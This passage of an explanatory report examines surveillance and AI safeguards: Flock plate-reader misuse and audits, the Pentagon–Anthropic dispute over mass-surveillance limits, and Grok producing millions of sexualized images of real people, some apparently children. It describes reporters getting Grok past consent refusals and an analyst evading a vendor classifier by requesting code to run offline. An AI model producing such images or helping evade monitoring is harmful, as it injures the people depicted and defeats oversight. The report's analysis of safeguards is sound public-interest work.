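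The log also shows which account ran a search, but not necessarily who was using it. Prosecutors allege that an Indianapolis officer used a colleague's login to look up his ex-wife more than 1,000 times. Flock made a second login step mandatory in August 2026, which should help prevent this unless the account's owner cooperates.

The most promising change is Audit Assistance, which Flock introduced in April 2026. It scans the logs for suspicious patterns, such as repeated searches for one plate or bursts of searches at night, regardless of the reason given for each search. This matters because a stalker can invent a reason but has to keep searching for the same person. In Lufkin, Texas, an officer allegedly looked up his ex-girlfriend and people she knew more than 10,000 times, and a program that only counted searches should catch that. Albany, Georgia, fired five officers after Audit Assistance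 flagged signs of misconduct, and the tool also alerted the Savannah police to misuse.

By mid-August just over a third of customers had adopted the tool voluntarily, and Flock will require it of all police customers by the end of 2026. Flock also plans to lock out officers whose searches look abnormal until an administrator reviews the searches. Nobody outside Flock has measured how much misuse the tool catches, and Flock keeps the tool's criteria secret so that officers cannot evade them. The ACLU notes that the tool could be finding 95% of violators or 5%. It seems less likely to catch a single improper search, such as the one for the woman in Texas. The administrator could also be the one misusing the system. The Washington Post found that the administrator is the police chief in some towns. In Braselton, the police chief was the person accused of misuse.

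### A comparison with five other systems

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares Flock with five other government systems: British facial-recognition vans, an Amsterdam program for detecting welfare fraud, an Israeli military targeting system, a policing platform in Xinjiang and face-recognition payment on the Moscow metro. It traces each system through ten stages, from original idea to current state, using public sources such as audits, procurement notices and news investigations. It then identifies features that help a government coerce people or escape accountability.

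They call Flock's reason box a symbolic safeguard, meaning one that exists on paper but lacks real enforcement, and so mainly makes a system look legitimate. They also argue that vague entries make audits ineffective. They conclude that safeguards in a system's operating rules are not enough because they rely on users to comply, and that developers should build technical protections into the system itself.

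The comparison shows that very different systems can have this weakness, but not how often it leads to abuse. Sania and colleagues chose only six systems and looked for features that enable authoritarian practices, leaving features that prevent such practices for later work. They examined most of their sources in July and August 2025, before the offense menu and Audit Assistance existed. Their statement that Flock cannot detect abuse by users is therefore out of date, though nobody knows how well Flock detects it now.

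The recommendation also needs a qualification, because the word filter is built into the software and still fails for the same reason as the written rules. Both rely on the officer to state the purpose of the search truthfully. The ban on out-of-state searches and the search for suspicious patterns avoid this problem by using facts that the officer doesn't supply.

### Flock's defense and the case for warrants

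Langley argues that some misuse is inevitable and that Flock's job is to help departments catch it. "No one elected me the police chief of America," he told Forbes in 2025. He said he had left safeguards optional because he expected local officials to require them, and that he acted when they didn't. He also argues that Flock exposed officers who were already abusing their power. A Flock investor called the number of cases "infinitesimally small".

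The 46 Flock cases amount to about one in 3,000 of the company's 140,000 active users. That figure includes only officers who were caught, and further cases surfaced within days of the Post's report. Langley is right that the logs supplied much of the evidence. But when the Braselton chief's former girlfriend sought a restraining order, the logs that would have shown the searches were not available to her, and a judge denied the order for lack of proof.

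Some critics, including the Institute for Justice, want a judge to approve each search in advance. Unlike a menu, a judge could ask for evidence, and the review would come from outside the police department. Christian Quinn, a former police commander in Virginia, objects that this could delay the response to an active threat. An emergency exception would partly address his objection, but police would probably still run far fewer routine searches.

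### Contracts, lawsuits and state laws

More than 50 agencies or jurisdictions canceled, suspended or rejected a contract or turned off their cameras between January and mid-August 2026, according to a tracker that Rankin and Lauer cite. That is few compared with 7,000 agencies, and other places are keeping the system. DeFlock The USA's *Sterling Heights Stays With Flock* (2026) reported in November that Sterling Heights, Michigan, would continue its contract.

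Flock had faced 23 federal lawsuits by August, according to Law Street Media's *Federal Courts Emerge as New Battleground*. Other lawsuits target cities. The Institute for Justice, for example, has sued Norfolk and San Jose, arguing that tracking drivers without a warrant violates the Constitution.

No federal law governs the cameras, though in July Republican members of Congress introduced at least two bills to restrict them. Thirteen states require police to audit plate-reader searches, and at least eight make misuse a crime. Washington's new Driver Privacy Act limits storage to 21 days and bans use for immigration or reproductive healthcare enforcement. Flock lowered its default storage period from 30 days to seven in August, but existing customers keep their current periods unless they change them.

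Idaho has no criminal law specifically against misusing plate readers. A sheriff there searched for his wife's car several times a day for weeks and said he had been checking the system's reliability. The state's attorney general concluded that he could not prove a crime.

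## The Pentagon dispute over mass domestic surveillance

Police departments formally accepted Flock's limits, but some officers then evaded them. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, refused to accept any limits on its lawful use of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic insisted on a contract that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons.

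### Anthropic's terms

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Much of what the public knows about the arrangement comes from the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. By January 2026 the terms for Pentagon work were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

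For a long time the Pentagon did not treat these terms as a danger. One of its agencies granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That fall the two sides began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended them in three months of emails with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei wrote that AI changes what surveillance can do to Americans "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Anthropic also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans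 than its user intended, and it could claim some expertise on that risk because it had trained and tested the model. Amodei's point about existing law was a judgement about what the law ought to forbid, and the Pentagon did not think a supplier should be able to enforce such a judgement.

### The ultimatum and the label

On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24 and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. It is hard to see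 how both threats could be sincere, since a company too dangerous for the government to use would not also be one it needed to compel.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael was still sending Amodei draft contract language and wrote that they were "very close".

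The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began dropping Claude within days. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and the company estimated that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

### OpenAI's agreement and the March amendment

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on February 27, the day of the deadline. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines". Two are close to Anthropic's, and the third rules out high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the published contract language lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", which is essentially the phrase Anthropic had refused. The contract requires intelligence work with private information to comply with the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance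 Act and other existing rules. It also forbids "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities". An official could reasonably read these terms as a promise to obey the law.

After heavy criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added two sentences to their deal on March 2. The first forbids anyone to use the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". The second records the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring, including by buying or using commercially acquired personal information. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the services without a new agreement. Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026) quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,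 as saying the original deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

### Why the term is hard to define

American agencies often need a court's permission to demand a person's location history from a phone company. They can also buy similar records from data brokers, and have treated doing this without a warrant as lawful. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency bought Americans' phone location data with its lawyers' approval, which became public in 2021. OpenAI's head of national security, Katrina Mulligan, had told a user of X that the Pentagon had no legal authority to get or analyze such data at scale. A declassified 2022 report describes government agencies, including the Pentagon, doing so.

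Suppose an analyst looking for a foreign spy buys a year of location records for every phone that passed a naval base. The records cover 200,000 people, nearly all of them Americans who live nearby. If mass surveillance depends on how many people the records cover, the analyst has already carried it out, and so has almost anyone who works with bulk data. If it depends on how many people she singles out, she could run every American's movements through a model without breaking a ban on mass surveillance, as long as she singled out only a few.

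"Domestic" is also hard to define. Agencies that intercept foreigners' communications also collect their conversations with Americans, and the government regards this "incidental collection" as legal. The word "surveillance" may not cover analysis. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept he doubted that the Pentagon would apply the word to dossiers a model compiled from federal and commercial databases. Yet AI makes the most difference in analysis. Brokers were selling the records long before Claude existed, but no agency had enough staff to read them all.

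OpenAI's principles for national security partnerships, published in July 2026, cover analysis as well as collection. They rule out "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring" of people within a government's own jurisdiction. This protects a foreign student in Ohio, whom the March amendment probably leaves out because she is neither a US national nor a permanent resident. But the word "unauthorized" makes the rule depend on what the law allows. The principles also forbid using AI to retaliate against people for exercising their rights, or to infer sensitive traits and use them to someone's disadvantage. Those rules don't depend on authorization, and they are closer to what people fear. However, an official may break them by how they use the model's answer weeks later, when neither the model nor OpenAI is involved.

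### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Anthropic was worried about surveillance that is already legal. Critics of OpenAI's deal argue that a "lawful use" clause cannot address this, because it forbids only what is already illegal. The March amendment goes further, but it opens with the words "consistent with applicable laws" and covers only intentional surveillance. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept that "intentional" was a "get out of jail free card". The article describes a 2013 Senate hearing where James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, denied that the NSA collected data on millions of Americans and added "not wittingly". Documents leaked by Edward Snowden soon showed that the NSA was collecting such data.

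Outsiders also cannot check the published sentences against the rest of the contract, which neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon has released. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, told The Intercept that only publication could settle what the contract means. Some critics have interests of their own. Carson co-founded a political action committee that Anthropic partly funds, and The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright. Those interests matter less for their objections to the wording, which anyone can check against the published sentences.

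OpenAI replied that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it, and that the contract now makes this explicit. It also said the contract refers to the surveillance laws as they are today, so a later change in the law would not loosen the limits. OpenAI said it could terminate the agreement if the Pentagon broke the terms, and that it did not rely on the contract alone.

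The reply is convincing about the case where a Pentagon office buys Americans' location records in order to track them with OpenAI's model. That would plainly breach the amendment, even if the office's lawyers considered the purchase legal. The analyst at the naval base is a harder case, because she set out to track a spy. Freezing the law as it stands protects against a future Congress that loosens it, but today's law already permits the purchases. The published excerpt gives a date for the Pentagon's weapons directive but doesn't specify which version of the surveillance laws applies.

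Only legislation would bind every vendor and every agency. OpenAI said in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) that it supports efforts to legislate on domestic surveillance.

### Who can see a breach and who can stop it

OpenAI argued that its agreement was stronger than Anthropic's because other labs had weakened their technical safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. Lin's order largely supports this claim for Claude Gov. Anthropic's limits were purely contractual. The company could not read the Pentagon's prompts or see the risk score that the software gave each one, and the software could not block anything. Once the Pentagon or a contractor had deployed a model, Anthropic could not alter it or switch it off.

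| Safeguard | Who can see a breach | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract wording | Pentagon staff; the vendor only if somebody tells it | Pentagon officials; the vendor can object, sue or end the contract afterwards |
| Refusals trained into the model | The user, who sees the refusal | The model, for that request only |
| Cloud-only deployment | Whoever runs the service, if they may read its records | Whoever runs the service, by suspending it |
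| Classifiers the vendor controls | The vendor, if it receives the alerts | The vendor, by setting the classifier to block |
| Cleared vendor staff | The staff, on projects they can observe | Pentagon officials or the vendor, if the staff persuade them to act |

A contract offers the least protection against misuse that is kept secret. If a Pentagon office had used Claude Gov to profile protesters, Anthropic would have learned of it only from a leak, a news report or an official who complained.

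A trained refusal works without anyone monitoring the model's use, which makes it attractive in a classified setting. But it has the flaws that Hussain and Vincent's tests found in ChatGPT, and it also blocks legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, presumably ones about dangerous diseases. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency.

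Cloud-only deployment means that the model runs in a data center, not on a device in the field. OpenAI cites this as a reason its models cannot power autonomous weapons, but not as a reason they cannot conduct mass surveillance. The omission seems right, because a data center is where someone would analyze millions of records. Against surveillance, the cloud is useful because the vendor can run other safeguards there. Cloud companies also helped host and test Claude Gov, but Anthropic still couldn't see what happened on it.

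Classifiers may be the biggest difference between the two arrangements. OpenAI says it runs and updates them itself, so it can independently verify that nobody crosses its red lines. If so, it could detect and block a pattern across thousands of requests, which Anthropic could not. This works best if the model has to read every record. But an analyst could instead ask for a short program that matches phone locations with a list of names, then run it on fifty million records on the Pentagon's own computers, leaving the classifier only one ordinary coding request to check.

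OpenAI's cleared engineers and researchers could ask what the program is for. But there will be few of them in a department with more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian employees, and OpenAI has not explained what they can inspect. If they found a breach, secrecy laws would limit whom they could tell. The Intercept cites a CNBC report that Altman told his staff Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon uses the technology.

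OpenAI's later statements are more modest than its February claim to be "confident that this cannot happen". In the principles, OpenAI accepts that its view of some sensitive settings "may appropriately be limited". OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) states that the company does not and should not oversee the government, and offers $5 million in training, technical support and credits to the public bodies that do. These bodies can examine classified records and question officials, so they may be better placed than a vendor to find a breach, if they have the staff and political backing to look.

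### The argument for leaving limits to elected government

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. He and Trump added insults, but the underlying argument is serious. Voters choose the president and Congress and can remove them, but have no such power over Amodei. Congress has decided, after public debate, which kinds of surveillance to forbid. Courts interpret those laws, and Congress can amend them if they are out of date. A company that writes stricter rules into a contract is in effect making law for one department without voters' approval. The next company may write different rules, and officers would then have to know which supplier's moral rules applied to each tool.

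The dispute also has a practical side, because a commander can't plan around a supplier who might object halfway through an operation. In a sworn declaration, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had stated at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude during a military operation. Amodei said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and he confirmed to the Pentagon that it had no objection to that one.

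The companies accept much of this. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. OpenAI says in its principles that democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI, and warns against leaving that decision to "a small group of private actors".

The argument is weaker for surveillance at home than for decisions in war. Elections and a free press keep a government accountable, and a government that can monitor its critics cheaply can weaken both. In its principles, OpenAI gives this as a reason to rule out mass domestic surveillance. The argument also supports buying from another supplier more clearly than punishing a company that declines to sell. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon make such a switch.

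It is also hard to reconcile with the deal the Pentagon had just made with OpenAI. Michael's March 2 memorandum supporting the label warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of an operation, though Anthropic had no means of doing so. Yet according to OpenAI, the Pentagon had agreed three days earlier to let OpenAI run and update the classifiers around its model. That may give OpenAI more technical power over military requests than Anthropic ever had.

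### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth excluded Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to challenge the exclusions in two courts. The case before Lin concerned a 2010 procurement statute and the wider bans that Trump and Hegseth had announced online. On August 27, 2026, she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. She relied partly on the officials' own words, including Michael's memorandum, which cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason its risk level rose. She also held that the Fifth Amendment entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to respond before the government acted. That chance might have mattered, because Anthropic could have explained that it had no access to deployed models. By the time of the ruling, the government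 conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and relied on its loss of trust in the company.

Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit the statute, which defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She thought the government's conduct showed that it did not really fear sabotage. It had threatened to compel Anthropic's services, kept negotiating after it designated the company a risk, and by April was discussing joint work on Anthropic's new Mythos model. MeriTalk reported that her ruling permanently blocked the designation but left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor by lawful means.

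The second designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and Anthropic challenged it in the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. In April the court declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed limited financial harm to one company against having courts manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict. On September 25, a panel ruled 2-1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

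*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the view that Claude posed a national security risk covered by the 2018 law. The majority noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks government users requested. It also cited a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation. On free speech, it held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company supported regulating AI. It found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. The majority concluded that the president and the secretary of war must balance the competing risks.

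The courts therefore drew opposite conclusions about the government's motive from largely the same events. Both rulings can stand for now because they concern different designations, and Lin also ruled on public bans that went beyond what either statute seems to allow. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, but the wider punishment remains unlawful. Neither decision settles what counts as mass domestic surveillance.

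The D.C. Circuit's remark about refusals could affect other developers. A refusal is one of the few safeguards that can work when the vendor can't see what a customer is doing. If refusing government users can help label a supplier a security risk, developers who want federal work have a reason to train fewer refusals into their models, including refusals of surveillance requests.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take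 the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive. Lin's ruling may not be final either, since Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### Government exceptions in the November 2026 policies

Anthropic's general usage policy would rule out much of what police and armies do with data. It bans tracking people without their consent, including for battlefield management, predictive policing and monitoring in law enforcement investigations. It also bans using Claude to suggest whom to investigate or arrest, though police and courts may use Claude for legal research.

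But Anthropic may sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that tailor these restrictions to the customer's mission and legal powers, if it judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate to mitigate the harm. The clause doesn't rule out any specific use. In 2026 Anthropic held to its ban on mass surveillance of Americans even though doing so caused the company serious harm, but the ban was a term of its Pentagon contracts, and its published policy would let it drop the ban from the next one.

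OpenAI's policy requires the company's review and approval before anyone uses its services for national security, law enforcement or intelligence purposes. OpenAI considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. Unlike Anthropic's clause, the policy sets a minimum for every approved customer, because all must follow the prohibition on mass domestic surveillance in the company's principles. The strength of that minimum depends on the prohibition's qualifier, "unauthorized or unconstrained".

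Both policies leave the decision to the company, and neither requires it to publish what it approved. OpenAI expects its approvals to form a kind of "case law" that clarifies the principles over time, but it promises to share those precedents only within the company, as far as secrecy allows. A resident of the town beside the naval base could read both policies in full and still not know whether an agency had permission to use either company's model to analyze her phone's movements.

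## Grok and sexualized images of real people

Anyone on X could see what people did with Grok around New Year 2026, whereas Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has its own app and website, as well as an account on X, the social network Musk also owns. Users can tag that account in a public post, and it replies publicly, with pictures if they ask for them.

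On December 29, 2025, X gave its users a feature for altering real photographs, according to The Independent. They could use it for ordinary edits, such as recoloring a jacket, but many used it to undress classmates or politicians, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that users needed only a picture and a few words, and that some of the people they undressed were children.

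### How many images Grok made

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced between December 29 and January 8. With the help of AI, it classified 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualized. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the scaled-up total as 3,002,712. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* converts this to 190 a minute for eleven days. The sample also contained 101 sexualized images of children, which implies about 23,000 in all.

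Sampling error hardly affects the larger estimate, because the sample is so big. It matters more for the images of children. The sample had 101 of these, which is compatible with a true total of about 19,000 to 28,000, or more than 1,700 a day even at the low end. Vergnolle writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but 23,000 is the middle of that range. The center counted sexualized images of people who were likely children, which is not quite the same as the legal category of child sexual abuse images.

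The content of the 3 million images is less certain. The total covers everything Grok's image feature produced in those days, so it presumably includes images of invented people and of users who altered their own pictures. The number of real people undressed against their will must be smaller, by an unknown amount.

The New York Times (2026) instead collected 525,000 images that Grok posted from January 1 to 7, used one AI model to pick out those with women in them and another to pick out the sexual ones, and then checked a selection by hand. It estimated 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days, or about 200,000 a day. The center, which also counted men and children, estimated 273,000 a day. The two estimates are close enough that a large error in either is unlikely. The research group AI Forensics looked at posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1. According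 to Computer Weekly, it found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women.

Many of the images Grok made showed women in "minimal attire", such as bikinis and underwear they had never worn, rather than nude. This difference matters a good deal for the laws described below.

### What X restricted and what reporters still got

X first restricted the feature to paying users, on January 9. Most people on X don't pay, so fewer people could use it, and attaching a payment card to each request may deter some abusers. But subscribers could still make sexualized images of real women, and the harm to those women is the same whether or not the user pays.

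On January 14 X went further and said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reported that X also announced that Grok's image tool would stop undressing real people in places where doing so is illegal. This block presumably depends on the user's location. If so, it protects a woman in Manchester from users in the UK but not from users in countries without such a law, whose pictures of her can still reach Manchester.

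The new limits had a gap because Grok was available in several places. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes a test in which a reporter from The Verge asked Grok to remove the clothes from pictures of himself. It did so for free in the Grok app, on the Grok website and in the chatbot window on X, and the website didn't require an account. The test harmed no one because the reporter had consented, but Grok had no way to verify that he was the person in the pictures.

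Reuters ran the most informative test, reported in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (February 3, 2026). Nine reporters gave Grok a series of prompts and told it that the people in the photographs did not consent. According to a summary by the security company Malwarebytes, Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round, and in 31 of those 45 the reporters had said that the subject was vulnerable or would be humiliated. Five days later, it produced them for 29 of 43 prompts. The rate fell from 82% to 67%, though with so few prompts the drop could be chance.

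These percentages don't measure how often Grok complied with ordinary users' requests, because the reporters wrote their prompts as scenes of abuse. The result is also worse for xAI because the Reuters prompts stated their purpose, whereas the surveillance requests that ChatGPT helped with in Hussain and Vincent's tests often didn't. OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's systems refused the same Reuters prompts and warned the reporters about non-consensual content, so it was evidently technically possible for the industry to refuse them in early 2026.

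WIRED reporters opened hundreds of public links to pictures and videos on Grok's website for *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (June 2026). Dozens led to sexualized material, some of it made without the subject's consent. The pages carry no dates, so some of the material may predate the January limits, but people had shared a few of the links on X within days of the article. Grok doesn't seem to publish what it makes by default, so the reporters probably saw only a small part of it.

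### Where a limit can act

X announced what Grok would no longer do but gave little detail about how it would prevent it. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which now bans nudification systems, mentions measures developers can take, from cleaning the training data to filtering the generated images. Some of these measures are harder to get around than others, and every one of them limits what well-meaning users can do.

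The earliest safeguard is to delete nude and sexual pictures from the training data. An image model learns what things look like from captioned pictures, so one that has seen almost no nudity will draw it badly, however a user words the request. It will also be a poor tool for a surgeon showing a patient what a mastectomy scar looks like, or for an art student studying Renaissance painting. Deleting these pictures would have stopped only part of what happened on X, because the model could still have drawn people in bikinis. To prevent that, a developer would have to delete every beach picture too, and swimwear shops would lose a cheap way to produce catalog pictures.

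A prompt filter checks a request before the image model acts on it. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that OpenAI and Google block requests to show a person naked or in a sexual act, but that people can get around these blocks. The text of a request is also weak evidence of whether it is abusive. A request to put the woman in a photograph into a swimsuit might come from a retailer who has paid her to model, or from a boy in her class. A filter strict enough to block the boy also blocks the retailer, and probably a charity that needs an illustration for a leaflet on breast screening.

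Developers can also use face detection software to check whether an uploaded picture contains a real person, and block some or all edits if it does. This restricts satirists who work from photographs of ministers and people who want to touch up their own portraits, but not painters and designers who work with invented figures. The software can't determine whether the person pictured agreed to the edit unless the developer adds a consent check like the one OpenAI built for its video app Sora.

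An output classifier screens the finished image before the user sees it, so clever wording in the prompt does little to get around it. But it detects bare skin without accounting for context, so it may block a medical diagram or a photo of a nude statue. It also misses some sexualized images, and at Grok's volume even a small error rate adds up. If xAI had run a classifier that caught 98% of the 3 million sexualized images, about 60,000 would still have got through. In practice the number would have been lower, since many users would have stopped asking after repeated refusals.

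xAI's remaining option was to release a version of Grok that made pictures from text but could not edit uploaded photographs. This is the only one of these measures that is fully a capability limit, because it involves no judgement that a user could fool. It also rules out the widest range of legitimate uses, including removing a stranger from a holiday picture and letting a clothing shop's customers try on a coat virtually. A narrower version would edit photographs but never the bodies or clothes of people in them. That would restore most of the lost uses, but it would depend on detecting people correctly and so would again make errors. Even the strict version would leave famous people somewhat exposed, because a model may have learned their faces in training and not need a photograph.

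Shops could regain some of these uses through verified access, with a contract and signed releases from their models. Satirists are harder to accommodate, because a politician is unlikely to sign a release for a picture that makes fun of her. Checking satirists' credentials instead would create another problem, since the company would then be deciding who may mock politicians.

### The European ban

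The EU's ban on nudification systems, which has applied since December 2, 2026, added two entries to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material.

Michael McNamara, an MEP who helped steer the law through, called it "an outright ban on AI nudification apps" in the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement. This is accurate for apps made for that purpose, but general image generators and chatbots face a conditional rule. Their providers break it if such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards".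 Those safeguards must "reliably prevent" the material, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and "correct observed or reported misuse".

A company can therefore keep a model that is able to generate images of nude people, provided that the product it sells has strong enough safeguards. How strong they must be is open to argument. "Reliably prevent" sounds close to "cannot", but the preamble's wording is milder and requires only measures that match the state of the art and "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. The standard will depend partly on what competitors do. A company whose product complies with prompts that three rivals refuse would have trouble calling its safeguards adequate.

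The ban is narrower than many people probably assume, because its preamble excludes realistic pictures of partly nude people if no intimate parts are visible and nothing sexually explicit is happening. It would not cover most bikini pictures like those that spread widely on X in January, however distressing they are to the women in them. X's own January limit on revealing clothing was stricter as written. Other laws, such as those on privacy or the right to one's image, may still apply.

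The drafters allowed most of the legitimate uses that a blunt capability limit would remove. Medical simulations and virtual fitting rooms are allowed if they expose nothing intimate or if the person shown has agreed, and doctors don't need consent in an emergency. Brightening an existing nude photograph doesn't count as manipulation, because it exposes nothing new. Art is protected if it isn't realistic. Satire has no separate exemption, so a photorealistic image of a naked president is unlawful, although a cartoon of one is lawful. A researcher who tests whether a system will produce child sexual abuse material risks committing a crime, but the preamble treats such testing as legitimate where national law provides a defense.

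Users break the ban only if they use a system in order to make such material. But the AI Act doesn't apply to private, non-professional use, so criminal law has to cover cases such as a pupil who uses AI to make a fake nude image of a classmate.

Fines for violating the AI Act's ban go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For small companies the lower figure applies, so a nudification app that takes in €1 million a year risks at most €70,000. That may not deter its owners much, though regulators can also have a system taken off the market.

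National authorities are responsible for most of the enforcement. Köver reports that Germany's Bundesnetzagentur has received more than 40 new posts for its work on the AI Act. But according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026), 81 members of the European Parliament warned in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing the ban. These gaps matter less for Grok than for small apps, because the European Commission itself supervises AI systems built into very large platforms such as X.

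### Removal duties and two slow investigations

In the United States, the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, but doesn't require image generators to refuse to make them. It also requires platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

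Platforms had until May 19, 2026 to set up their removal process, so the duty came too late for the January images. It would have been of limited use against them anyway, because the law, like the European ban, covers nudity and sexual acts but not bikinis, and the victim has to find and report each picture. At the rate the center estimated, Grok would have made more than half a million more sexualized images in the 48 hours a platform has to remove one. A removal duty works much better when there are only a few pictures, such as when a woman's former partner has posted three of her.

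In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation into X on January 12. The law firm RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* explains that the Online Safety Act requires platforms to take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering the most serious illegal content, which includes non-consensual intimate images. When X announced its restrictions two days later, Ofcom welcomed them but continued its investigation. Like those restrictions, Ofcom's powers leave a gap around the standalone Grok service. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that Ofcom can't investigate that service for creating illegal images, because the Act doesn't cover images that a chatbot makes for one user in private.

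Nine months later, on October 14, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that the case had reached the stage where Ofcom decides whether X broke the law. It also reported that X had tightened its age checks for pornography and that there were new restrictions on Grok. Before making a final decision against X, Ofcom must issue a provisional one and let the company respond. In September, Ofcom gave technology companies a few weeks to introduce measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes.

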